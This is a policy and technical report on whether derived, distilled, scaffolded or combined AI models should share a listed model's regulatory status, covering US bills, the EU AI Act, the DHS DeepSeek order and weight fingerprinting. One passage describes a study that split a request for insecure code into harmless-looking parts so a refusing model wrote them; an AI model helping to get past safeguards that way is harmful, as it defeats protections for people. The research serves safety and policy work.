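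Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 lets people train other models on Llama's outputs, but the name of any such model they distribute must begin with "Llama". DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence and expressly allowed distillation. According to AsiaOne, OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models.

A licence binds only people who accepted it, so Google's licence for Gemma would not bind someone who merely finds a trillion tokens of the model's answers on a public website. A statute or treaty could bind that person, and the purpose test would be useful in either.

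### The dispute over Chinese developers

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, citing evidence that included internet addresses and details of the requests. In July, a White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable to build its Kimi K3 model (Johnson 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). The US had lifted its export controls on Fable 5 three weeks earlier. If the controls had still applied and had covered models distilled from Fable 5, Kimi K3 would have been a controlled item already in China.

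The volumes are small beside C's training data. If each answer averaged 2,000 tokens, all 16 million would come to 32 billion tokens, and DeepSeek's share to 300 million. DeepSeek used more than five times as many examples to make its own R1 students as there were answers in that share. But small datasets can be valuable. According to AsiaOne, researchers in a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and made 10,750 bilingual examples from them to train a Qwen model.

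That case comes from a November 2026 Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. An earlier Reuters review, in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found military researchers using OpenAI's and Anthropic's outputs in the same way. These documents show that the practice is common, but not how much it contributes to China's best models. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason those models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed this and credited advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic says the progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but it sells a competing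 product and supports export controls. None of these sources has published an experiment that separates the effect of distillation from the other causes.

Congress's main response so far is a bill that regulates developers' conduct. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced, defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to train or improve another model by evading access controls, using false credentials or breaking terms that forbid such training. The State Department would publish a list of attackers, naming people and companies but not the student models they had trained. A committee of agencies would decide whether to add the attackers to the Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations, and the President could also freeze their assets. If one developer made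 C with permission from M's owner and another made an identical model through fake accounts, only the second developer would be an attacker under the bill.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April 2026, and CBO's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimated its cost at $35 million through 2031. It has not become law, and Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass it in mid-November. Critics cited by 何 (2026) in a Taiwanese news report, *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, object that private terms of service are a poor basis for federal sanctions because they vary and change often. These critics would require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction before sanctions could apply. A separate House bill from October would have the US standards agency NIST write voluntary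 guidance on preventing distillation attacks. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, notes that NIST would first have to define a distillation attack.

A Senate proposal comes much closer to extending a listed model's status to models derived from it. A provision described in the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* already bars the Pentagon from using AI from DeepSeek or its parent company, High Flyer. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Section 1651 of the Senate's next defence bill would name more Chinese developers and also cover "derivative models". These are models substantially derived from a restricted one by fine-tuning, distillation, quantisation or merging. The section was still a proposal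 in October.

If an American company fine-tuned Llama on R1's answers, the result could be a derivative under that section. If the Pentagon's worry is hidden behaviour planted in Chinese models, evidence from Cloud and colleagues suggests that the fine-tuned Llama carries less of that risk than a direct fine-tune of R1, because it has a different base model. It could still learn any slant that is visible in R1's answers. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude write censorship-safe answers to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid such topics.

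### Chains of students and public text

One objection to a broad rule on distillation is that it would soon cover almost every model. If each new model learns from three earlier ones, it can have up to 3^5 = 243 ancestors five generations back. Developers also train on web pages, many of which contain text written by popular models. Suppose a developer collects 15 trillion tokens from the web, and the listed model M wrote one in every 100,000. The new model then learns from 150 million of M's tokens, although its developer never queried M.

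The objection is right about a rule that counts any use of outputs, however small or indirect. Setting a minimum amount of text would not be enough to fix the rule, because those 150 million accidental tokens are half the estimated size of DeepSeek's alleged collection from Claude and several times what the Shanghai researchers probably used. The deliberate cases differ because somebody chose the questions and wanted the student model to answer as the teacher did.

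Covering only direct students of M would also solve the problem of numbers, but it would be very easy to evade. C's developer could have C write another trillion tokens and train a second model of the same size on them, and that model would not be covered. The writing would take 2×10^22 FLOP and the training 6×10^22, together less than 0.3% of the compute used to train M.

Multiplying shares along the chain doesn't help much either. If each of five students takes 30% of its training text from the model before it, M's share of the last is 0.3^5, or about 0.24%. But abilities don't necessarily shrink at that rate. A developer can preserve a skill through many generations by keeping only answers that pass a test, or lose it in the first by asking the wrong questions.

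A test that considers the developer's purpose and compares the student to M handles both problems better. The second student would be covered if its developer deliberately used C to reproduce M's listed ability and the student performed close to M on tests of that ability. The model trained on ordinary web text would not be covered unless it met a separate capability rule. Purpose is harder to prove than the amount of compute used, but the House bill lists circumstances from which an agency could infer it, including queries concentrated on particular abilities, coordinated accounts and timing that matches another model's development.

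Most of that evidence is in the records of the company that hosts the teacher. If M is open-weight, C's developer can generate the trillion tokens on its own machines, in which case no supplier will have a log of them. An investigator would then need the developer's records, or a test that detects M's influence in C's answers.

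## Does a scaffolded system built on a listed model count as that model?

Building E, the agent product that calls M over the internet, involved no training. Whether E belongs on the list with M depends on how much it can do that M can't do alone, and on whom the law holds responsible for the combination.

### How software makes a fixed model more capable

The tools in a scaffold let M check its work. If M writes a program, the scaffold can run it, return any error message and prompt M to fix it. Memory helps on tasks that last for hours, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. The scaffold saves notes and results and puts the relevant ones back into later prompts.

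Tools and memory help most on long tasks, where errors accumulate. If a task has 20 steps and M gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes the whole task with probability 0.9^20, or about 12%. If the scaffold helps M find and repair half of its mistakes, each step succeeds 95% of the time and the whole task about 36% of the time, so the success rate roughly triples with the same weights.

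A scaffold can also have M try the same task many times and keep the best result. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 5%, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 92%. This helps only if the successful attempt can be identified. Someone trying to break into a server knows at once which attempt worked, and a programmer can run tests, but nobody can check 50 plans for a laboratory experiment as easily. The formula also overstates the gain when the model cannot do some of the tasks at all. If M succeeds in 10% of its attempts at half the tasks and never at the other half, its average success rate per attempt is still 5%, but 50 attempts at each task will solve only about half the tasks.

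Some scaffolds run several copies of the model as a team of agents. One copy divides up the job, the others work on the parts at the same time, and the first combines their results. None of these methods changes the model's weights, which is why the study for the Joint Research Centre treated scaffolds as leaving the model unchanged.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for such improvements. The compute-equivalent gain of a scaffold is the factor by which a developer would have to multiply a model's training compute to improve its score by the same amount. Write S(C) for the score of a model trained with compute C, and S*(C) for its score with the scaffold. Then:

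gain = C′ ÷ C, where S(C′) = S*(C)

If scores rise by b points for every tenfold increase in training compute, a scaffold that adds g points raises scores as much as multiplying training compute by 10^(g ÷ b). That multiplier is the scaffold's gain. A scaffold that adds 7 points has a gain of 10^0.7, or about 5, on a test where tenfold compute adds 10 points, and about 2.2 on a test where tenfold compute adds 20.

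Davidson and colleagues took published results for tools, prompting methods, scaffolds, ways of choosing among answers, and ways of generating training data, and converted them into this unit. They ran no experiments of their own. Most techniques had a gain of more than 5, and some had a gain of more than 20. Where a technique needed fine-tuning, it typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

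A gain of 5 would make a model trained with 2×10^24 FLOP perform on that task like one trained with 10^25, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Its official count would still be 2×10^24, so a rule based on training compute would miss the improvement. But each gain applies only to a particular task, and the gains from two techniques can't be multiplied together, because both may correct the same mistakes. The unit is also meaningless for some tasks, such as reporting this morning's news, which a model can do with a search tool but not with any amount of extra training compute.

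The 2023 figures are also dated, because developers have since trained models to plan, use tools and check their own work. The weights now provide some of the abilities that scaffolds used to add.

### The same model in different scaffolds

Newer comparisons keep the model fixed and change only the software around it. *CORE-Bench is solved* (2025), by Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University, reported one of the largest differences. In each of their benchmark's 45 tasks, an agent receives the code and data behind a scientific paper and must reproduce its results. They ran four of Anthropic's models in both CORE-Agent, the benchmark's own scaffold, and Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent.

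| | In CORE-Agent | In Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

Opus 4.5 gained 36 points from a change of software. Kapoor and colleagues then checked its answers by hand and raised the score to 95%, because the automatic marking had rejected many correct answers. Opus 4.1 did worse in Claude Code, but by only four tasks.

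METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, got a very different result with the same product. *Measuring Time Horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) estimated the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, and neither product clearly beat the simpler scaffolds METR normally uses. The two findings are compatible, because CORE-Agent was a poor match for Opus 4.5, whereas METR had already built scaffolds that suited the models it tests. The gain from a scaffold therefore depends on the one it replaces, and switching from a mediocre scaffold to a good one can matter far more than switching from a good one to a better-known one.

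Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* (2025) reports that switching the scaffold changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight Chinese model.

The largest controlled comparison of agent teams is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by Kim and colleagues. They tested 180 combinations of model, task and team structure, each with the same tools and token budget. On financial analysis, where agents can research different parts separately, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.9% higher than a single agent. On a planning task where each step depends on the last, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent.

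Anthropic had earlier reported that a team of one lead Opus 4 agent and several Sonnet 4 agents beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on its internal research tasks. That comparison did not hold the number of tokens constant. Anthropic noted that its teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and that the number of tokens explained 80% of the variation in performance on a related test. Much of the team's advantage may have come from using more computation.

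### Can an unlisted model catch up with a listed one?

Suppose, as before, that a government listed M because it completed 60% of a set of hacking tasks. A developer then builds the best scaffold it can for N, a weaker, unlisted model. The results above suggest that N could also reach 60% if it was not far behind M to begin with. Sonnet 4.5, a smaller model than Opus 4.5, scored 20 points higher in Claude Code than Opus 4.5 did in CORE-Agent. If a regulator had listed Opus 4.5 because of its CORE-Agent score, a product built on Sonnet 4.5 would have exceeded that score.

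Repeated attempts can close a larger gap when a computer can check the results. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown and colleagues had DeepSeek's open-weight coding model try to fix each of a set of software bugs 250 times. With one attempt per bug, it fixed 15.9% of them. With 250 attempts, at least one succeeded on 56%. The best system of the time, which used stronger models, fixed 43% in a single attempt. The comparison favors the weaker model because it counts a bug as fixed if any attempt worked, and in practice somebody still has to find that attempt.

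Hacking tasks offer some of the same advantages, but here the evidence suggests that a stronger model helps more than a larger token budget. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran agents against a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts et al., 2026) reports that raising an agent's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. At the smaller budget, GPT-4o, from 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. Even with the full 59% gain, GPT-4o would have completed only 2.7. Ten times as many tokens might make up for a few months of progress between models, but not for the 18 months between these two.

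Anyone who can use M can also put it in the improved scaffold, so M can probably now beat the score that N is being compared against. But what matters for a list is whether N now has the ability that caused the government to act, and it may well have it. A capability threshold therefore needs to specify the scaffold and the budget along with the score. Testing every model in one standard scaffold makes the results comparable but underestimates what a determined user could do. Allowing the best scaffold available is more accurate, but a model's status could then change because someone else published a better scaffold.

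### Models inside products under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates a model and a scaffolded system built on it separately. It distinguishes a general-purpose model from an AI system, which is a model plus whatever makes it usable, such as an interface. Under recital 97, a model remains subject to the rules for models when it becomes part of a system. The model's provider therefore keeps its duties for the model, and the developer of the scaffolded system is responsible for that system as its provider.

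E's developer can't become the provider of a new model under the one-third test, because it has used no training compute. Its own duties are fairly light unless the Act treats E's purpose as high-risk. For most products they are mainly transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with a machine.

M's provider is partly responsible for abilities that appear only in a scaffold. Model providers may sign the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) as one way to show that they comply. The code commits signatories to test models with systemic risk under realistic conditions, including with scaffolds and tools equivalent to those that users are likely to have. This division of responsibility is sensible while scaffolds are predictable. M's provider can't test a scaffold that somebody invents a year later, but it does have to keep its risk assessment up to date.

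The division doesn't apply if M's maker has clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU market, including the use of M in systems meant for that market. If E's developer builds M into E and sells E in the EU anyway, then under the Commission's guidelines the developer counts as the provider of both M and E.

E's developer would then have every duty that applies to a model with systemic risk. It would have to document training it didn't carry out and protect weights it may never have held. If M's maker had not excluded the EU, the maker of A, who fine-tuned M and perhaps removed its safeguards, would have none of these duties under the one-third indicator. The rule makes sense as a way to stop unregulated models from entering the market inside products, since otherwise nobody in the EU would be responsible for M. But few developers could comply, so in practice it works more like a ban on importing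 the model.

It can be hard to tell whether a maker has excluded the EU. Meta's terms for Llama 3.2 withheld the rights to its image-reading models from companies based in the EU, but this restriction did not apply to end users of products containing them. An American company could therefore sell such a product to Europeans. Because the terms did not exclude use in systems meant for the EU market, Meta would probably have remained the provider.

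### When a change makes a new system

For high-risk systems, the Act's test of whether a modified system is still the same system doesn't depend on compute. High-risk systems include safety components of some regulated products and systems meant for listed uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. After a "substantial modification", the result counts as a new system and needs a new assessment. If someone other than the original provider made the change, they become the provider.

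Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which it was assessed. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the information systems researcher Daniel Schnurr, examines how the definition would work in practice. CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and companies, published it in a series that Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or commented on. The rules are not yet in force for high-risk systems. According to CERRE, EU negotiators agreed in 2026 to postpone compliance until late 2027 or 2028.

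Schnurr groups the changes that could matter by where they happen. Some alter the model itself, such as fine-tuning or distillation. Others alter the software around it, such as external tools, new data sources, agent scaffolding and system prompts (standing instructions to the model) that unlock new capabilities. Changes to filters and other safeguards form a third group, and changes in who oversees the system form a fourth. A new scaffold can therefore make a new system even though the model is the same, whereas only training counts when deciding whether a model is new.

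In one of Schnurr's examples, a retailer buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer later uses it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. These changes to the system's purpose, data and functions probably amount to a substantial modification. The answer is less clear if the retailer only lowers the cut-off for the shortlist through the supplier's own settings. No code or training data has changed, but the system may now treat some groups of applicants differently.

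In another variant, the supplier replaces the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer version. E faces the same situation whenever M's developer updates M. For a high-risk product, the result largely depends on whether the first assessment allowed for such updates. Providers can therefore reduce their future obligations by describing the expected changes broadly at the start. This is efficient if they have actually assessed those changes, but it also encourages vague descriptions.

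The definition depends on comparing a system with its assessed baseline, and most agent products don't have one. A general-purpose assistant has no single intended purpose, and nobody carried out a conformity assessment before its release. For such products, the test under the Act is instead whether someone has given the system a high-risk purpose. A company that sends CVs to an assistant through an API, with a prompt that ranks the applicants, becomes the provider of a high-risk system without changing the assistant. CERRE finds it uncertain whether the same applies when staff in the personnel department merely use the assistant to summarise CVs.

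The rule on changed purposes is even harder to apply to an agent that starts doing high-risk work during a wider task. Nobody decided to use the agent for that purpose, and Schnurr concludes that the rule is poorly suited to such cases.

A list of dangerous models would face a different problem, because the Act mostly defines high-risk uses by purpose, and the ability to break into computer networks is not a purpose. A new scaffold could make E much better at hacking without making it a high-risk system. Schnurr points to a more useful precedent in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products. Under that law's draft guidance, assessing a software update involves checking whether it enables new attacks, or makes a known risk more likely or more serious. A regulator could assess a scaffold the same way, provided it had recorded what M could do when M was listed.

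Schnurr also considers how to handle minor updates that together amount to a substantial modification. The EU's AI Office could check for this periodically, but that would create extra work for providers whose products had not changed substantially.

All of this assumes that companies know about each other's changes. CERRE finds no clear duty on an outsider who modifies a system to tell the original provider, and a company that sells access through an API may know little about what its customers build. The original provider must normally help the new provider of a high-risk system to comply, unless it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. But companies that supply components for high-risk systems have separate duties to help, without this exception, so an original provider that makes this statement may still have to help.

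### The order against DeepSeek

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) took a much simpler approach and covered products built on DeepSeek's models in the same order as DeepSeek's own. The order, dated 24 July 2026, told civilian federal agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and to remove what they already had. DHS published it in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on 20 October. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes the order as covering "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations".

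The legal basis is a 2018 law on the security of the government's supply chain. Under this law, a council of agencies can recommend orders that remove particular products from government systems or bar products or whole suppliers from government purchasing (Federal Register, 2023). There is very little precedent for interpreting such orders. According to the National Law Review, the first one announced under the government's 2023 contracting rule came in September 2025. It concerned Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company, not an AI developer.

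Neither "implementations" nor "developed using" has a settled meaning. The Stochastic Parrot's *DeepSeek Order* (2026), an AI-written analysis of the published text, reports that the six-page order does not define "implementations" and never uses the word "weights". An implementation could be a running copy of a DeepSeek model, a product that contains one, or any use of the company's technology. "Developed using" is also an odd choice, because it describes how a product was made rather than what it does.

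DHS's reasons help to narrow the possibilities. According to *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026), the Homeland Security secretary warned that DeepSeek stores data on servers in China, where the government has wide powers to obtain it, so prompts could expose sensitive information. Bot Mutiny adds that, according to the order, the models themselves might contain malware or other weaknesses. The table applies the wording and these two concerns to four kinds of product.

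| | Does the wording cover it? | Does using it send data to DeepSeek? | Does it contain DeepSeek's weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fine-tuned DeepSeek model, run in the US | Almost certainly | No | Yes |
| Another company's model, distilled from DeepSeek's | Probably | No | No |
| A product that calls DeepSeek's own service | Yes | Yes | No, but it runs on them |
| Software written with a DeepSeek model's help | Literally yes, though DHS may not have meant it | No | No |

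The product that calls DeepSeek's service is the clearest case because it raises both concerns. If the product instead calls a copy of the model hosted by an American company, the data need not go to China, but the wording still applies and any weakness in the weights remains.

A company that fine-tunes DeepSeek's weights on its own machines has plainly used them to develop its product. Fine-tuning requires running the model, so the argument that a downloaded file is not an "implementation" is weak. The concern about data does not apply here, so only the one about hidden weaknesses remains. The Stochastic Parrot reports that the only research cited for that concern is about DeepSeek's iPhone app. An agency seeking an exception for a fine-tuned model on its own computers would therefore have had a fairly good case.

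For distilled models, it matters who did the distilling. The six models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 are DeepSeek products, so the order covers them directly. If an American company ran R1 to collect answers and trained its own model on them, it developed that model using R1, so the order's wording probably covers it. Coverage is doubtful if the company instead downloaded a public collection of R1's answers prepared by somebody else. The company's model could be identical in both cases, and in neither would it contain DeepSeek's weights or send DeepSeek any data.

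Read literally, the wording could cover software written with a model's help. Suppose a programmer at a software company asked a DeepSeek model to write 200 lines of an accounting program. The company used a DeepSeek model to develop the program, but the finished product has no connection with DeepSeek. Under the literal reading, agencies would have to find out which assistants every supplier's programmers had used, including volunteers who contributed to open-source components. DHS probably did not intend that. Bot Mutiny paraphrases the order as covering products "built on" DeepSeek implementations, which is narrower and probably closer to what officials meant.

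The programmer's prompts are a better reason to worry, because they may contain an agency's code or data. A contract clause already deals with this. PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins* explains that contractors performing a federal contract may not use products from a supplier barred by an applicable order. If the clause applies, a contractor could not use DeepSeek to write software for an agency, even if the finished software contained nothing from DeepSeek. Unlike the order's phrase, the clause controls what the contractor does during the contract, so it does not bar every program that somebody once wrote with DeepSeek's help.

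According to Bot Mutiny, the part of the order on purchasing covers DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products, and only the part on removal mentions third-party products. Under a literal reading, an agency could buy a product built on DeepSeek but would then have to remove it at once.

Agencies could ask for an exception within 60 days of the order's issue. Counted from 24 July, that period ended on 22 September, four weeks before the order's publication. The agencies may well have received the order in July, but many suppliers of products built on DeepSeek would have first heard of it after the deadline.

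The Governor of Virginia's *EO 46*, from early 2025, was worded more narrowly, banning the DeepSeek app and any other application "developed by DeepSeek" from the state's devices and networks. Officials can apply that by checking the developer's name, but it would not stop an employee from using the same model through another company's app. The DHS order closes this gap, but violations are much harder to detect. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, calls third-party products a major tracking challenge. Suppliers don't always say which model they started from. Cursor, for example, acknowledged only after launching Composer 2 that the model was built on Kimi.

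### Routers

Many products use several models. A router is software that chooses which of them answers each request, usually to save money by sending easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. In *RouteLLM* (2024), Ong and colleagues trained routers to choose between GPT-4 and a cheaper open-weight model, Mixtral. On one test of conversation, their best router reached 95% of GPT-4's performance while sending GPT-4 only 14% of the questions. Mixtral was already fairly good at that test, which made the router's task easier.

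Suppose a router handles 1,000 requests a day and sends 20 of them to the listed model M. Under a containment test, the product counts as M. Adding a minimum share of requests, similar to the de minimis rule for exports, would exempt products that use M only occasionally, but it could also exempt products the list was meant to stop. The 20 requests are likely to be the hardest, and they may include every request that needed the ability for which the government listed M. A 10% minimum would still exempt this product, because only 2% of its requests go to M.

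A better measure is how much M adds to the product's performance. Testers can run the product on the relevant tasks as it is, then again with the best unlisted model in place of M. If the score drops from 60% to 35%, the product is passing on M's ability, however few requests M handles. If the score stays the same, M isn't adding any ability that the government was worried about. This test costs more than counting requests, and it needs the cooperation of whoever runs the router.

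If the rule only limits who may use M, a regulator could control individual requests rather than the whole product. M's supplier would refuse requests made on behalf of barred customers, and the router would send those to another model. This works if the router sends the supplier the customer's identity with each request. It would not work for an open-weight M, because the router's owner can run the model on its own machines.

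Agencies applying the DeepSeek order face the same choice. A product that sends one request in a thousand to a DeepSeek model still uses it, and the order sets no minimum. That strictness is reasonable if the concern is that data may leave the country, since a single request can contain a secret. The agency also has to know how the product routes requests, which the supplier can change overnight.

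### Groups of unlisted models

Someone can also build a system entirely from unlisted models. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang and colleagues (2024) had several open-weight models answer a question, then showed each model all the answers and asked for improved ones, over several rounds. The combined system scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which another AI model judges which of two answers is better, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model.

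Later work suggests that mixing different models was unnecessary. In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025), Li and colleagues combined several answers from the single best model and scored 6.6% higher on the same test than with a mixture. The test also measures which answers a judge prefers, not whether a system can do anything dangerous, so a high score is weak evidence that a group of ordinary models could match a listed one at hacking.

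Groups of models have a clearer advantage when their members have different strengths and different safeguards. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tried to produce code with security flaws. Claude 3 Opus was capable enough but refused to write it, while Llama 2 70B refused less but was too weak. Neither model alone succeeded more than 3% of the time. When the researchers used Llama to break the job into harmless-looking parts and sent the difficult parts to Claude, they succeeded 43% of the time, so testing each model separately would have missed almost all of this capability.

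The EU's compute rules are less strict for models that work together than for models merged into one. A merge of five separately trained models that each took 4×10^24 FLOP would count as 2×10^25 FLOP, twice the systemic-risk threshold. If a developer instead has the five models work together on every task, each still counts as a separate model, well below the threshold. The group is also more likely to be useful than the merge, because merging separately trained models rarely works.

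It is also hard to say who changed what. CERRE describes a hospital where one system estimates the risk of surgery, and others use that estimate to advise on anaesthetics and to decide when to raise an alarm after the operation. The first system's supplier improves it with newer data, as its original assessment allowed. The alarm system then becomes less reliable, because its supplier had tested it with the old estimates. Neither supplier has made a substantial modification, but the hospital's patients face a different risk.

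Rules based on descent or containment don't cover a group of unlisted models, because the group neither descends from a listed model nor contains one. Only a capability rule can cover it, and that rule would have to apply to the person who assembles or runs the group, because the models' developers may not know that anyone has combined them. Whoever built the group can test it as a whole but can also replace any member within minutes, so a test result would apply only to the combination tested.

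## Can a comparison of weights show that one model descends from another?

Rules based on descent need a way to establish it when a model's maker denies it or says nothing. An inspector who has both models' weights can check for descent by comparing them, because a derived model's weights usually still resemble the original's.

### Why descent leaves traces

Comparing weights can reveal descent because fine-tuning changes most of them only slightly, whereas models trained from different random starting weights store even the same skill in different places.

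The simplest way to measure the resemblance is to take the same matrix from both models, write out its weights as two long lists, a and b, and compute their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights in a. The result is 1 if the lists are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose M contains a matrix with the weights (0.5, −0.3, 0.2, 0.8). A fine-tuned copy with (0.52, −0.28, 0.19, 0.83) has a similarity of 0.999, while an unrelated matrix with (0.6, 0.7, 0.3, −0.1) has a similarity of 0.07. With only four weights, an unrelated matrix could easily score much higher by chance. With 16 million weights, a common size, two random matrices typically score within about 1 ÷ √16,000,000 = 0.00025 of zero.

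Tang, Wu and colleagues applied this measure to real models in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026). Unrelated pairs averaged 0.034. A version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on 5 million tokens scored 0.998 against the original. Llemma, a mathematics model made by training Llama 2 on about 700 billion more tokens, scored 0.51. That much training by an outsider would pass the EU's one-third threshold, so the measure can still show descent in a model that the Commission would treat as new.

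But plain cosine similarity missed some descendants. Versions of Llama 2 that researchers had pruned to less than half its size scored only 0.02 to 0.03, no higher than unrelated models, because the remaining weights no longer lined up with the originals.

### Reordering and rescaling

Each unit in a network layer has a row of incoming weights in one matrix and a column of outgoing weights in the next. The order of the units within a layer is arbitrary. If somebody swaps two units along with both sets of weights, the network adds the same terms in a different order and gives the same answers.

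In the example, each unit has two incoming weights, so swapping the units turns (0.5, −0.3, 0.2, 0.8) into (0.2, 0.8, 0.5, −0.3). The similarity to the original drops from 1 to −0.27, although the model behaves exactly as before. When Tang and colleagues reordered the units throughout Llama 3.1 8B, its similarity to the original fell to 0.04. In many architectures, somebody can also double a unit's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones without changing the model's answers.

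Good methods therefore measure quantities that such changes do not affect. One candidate is a matrix's singular values, which are the factors by which it stretches its inputs in different directions. In the example, they are 0.85 and 0.54 both before and after the swap.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, give the general argument. Suppose somebody replaces a matrix W with

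W′ = c × P × W × Q

where P and Q reorder or rotate the units and c is a positive number. Every singular value is then c times what it was, so the ratios between them stay the same. Zhang and colleagues summarise each matrix by how quickly its largest values fall off, which depends only on those ratios. Their number for Llama 3.1 is about 2.85, and it is almost identical for Tulu 3, which another developer made from Llama 3.1 by further training. Llama 2 has a clearly different one. The argument does not cover every change that preserves behaviour, such as rescaling each unit by a different amount.

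A quantity that reordering doesn't change may still change during long training. Tang and colleagues tested an older method, part of a system called HuRef, that also relies on such quantities. It scored a perfect 1.0000 after every reordering but less than 0.02 on both Llemma and Code Llama, which are heavily retrained descendants of Llama 2.

### Spectral fingerprints

Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, built a fingerprint from singular values. For each matrix, they compute

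t = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²)

where the σs are the singular values. This equals the square root of the sum of the squared weights, so nobody has to work out the singular values themselves. In the example, t is √1.02, or about 1.01, in either order. Calculating t for every layer gives a curve that rises and falls through the depth of the model, with a separate curve for each of seven types of matrix. Chen and colleagues then correlate each curve with the other model's and average the seven results. If one model has fewer layers, they stretch its curves to fit.

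They tested 57 pairs of published models; their count of more than 110 also includes copies to which they had added a little random noise. The 20 pairs with a common base all scored at least 0.997. Among the other 37, the highest score was 0.930, for two models of different sizes from the same series, and no pair from different developers exceeded 0.63. Any cut-off between 0.930 and 0.997 would have sorted all 57 correctly. The gap is wide, but 37 pairs are too few to estimate how often a chance match would occur among millions of models.

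The noise also changed some scores considerably, although Chen and colleagues describe them as stable. The score for Mistral 7B and its larger relative Mixtral fell from 0.87 to 0.43. Scores for pairs with a common base, which matter most for showing descent, barely changed.

This score is nearly 1 for every close relative, so it can't show how much a descendant has changed. To measure change, Chen and colleagues compare the directions in which the two models' matrices stretch their inputs most. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.976 against a version fine-tuned on 5,200 examples and 0.889 against one fine-tuned on 52,000, so this measure responds to the amount of training. But Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.823 against its official instruction-tuned version and only 0.357 against a copy of itself rounded to 4 bits. A rule that used this measure to test for change could treat B, the quantised copy of M, as more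 changed than a thoroughly retrained model.

*Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) presents another spectral method, which uses only one type of matrix and needs no test prompts. The paper evaluates the method on 29 pairs and leaves merging, larger models and chance matches in large registries for further study.

### Comparing the computation across layers

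An inspector who can run both models can also compare their activations, the numbers that each layer produces while the model reads a text. Tang and colleagues found that giving both models the same texts and checking whether their activations are similar produces false matches. REEF, an established method of this kind, scored all 672 unrelated pairs above the cut-off of 0.5, with an average of 0.73.

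They traced the problem to two causes. The first is that REEF uses only 200 texts, while a layer produces thousands of numbers for each text, and with so few texts the similarity formula gives inflated results. Two sets of random numbers scored 0.976. A corrected formula lowered that score to 0.001, but seven unrelated models still averaged 0.69. The second cause is that models trained on similar text apparently come to represent it in similar ways, whoever trained them. The same architectures with random weights averaged 0.46, so training produced much of the similarity.

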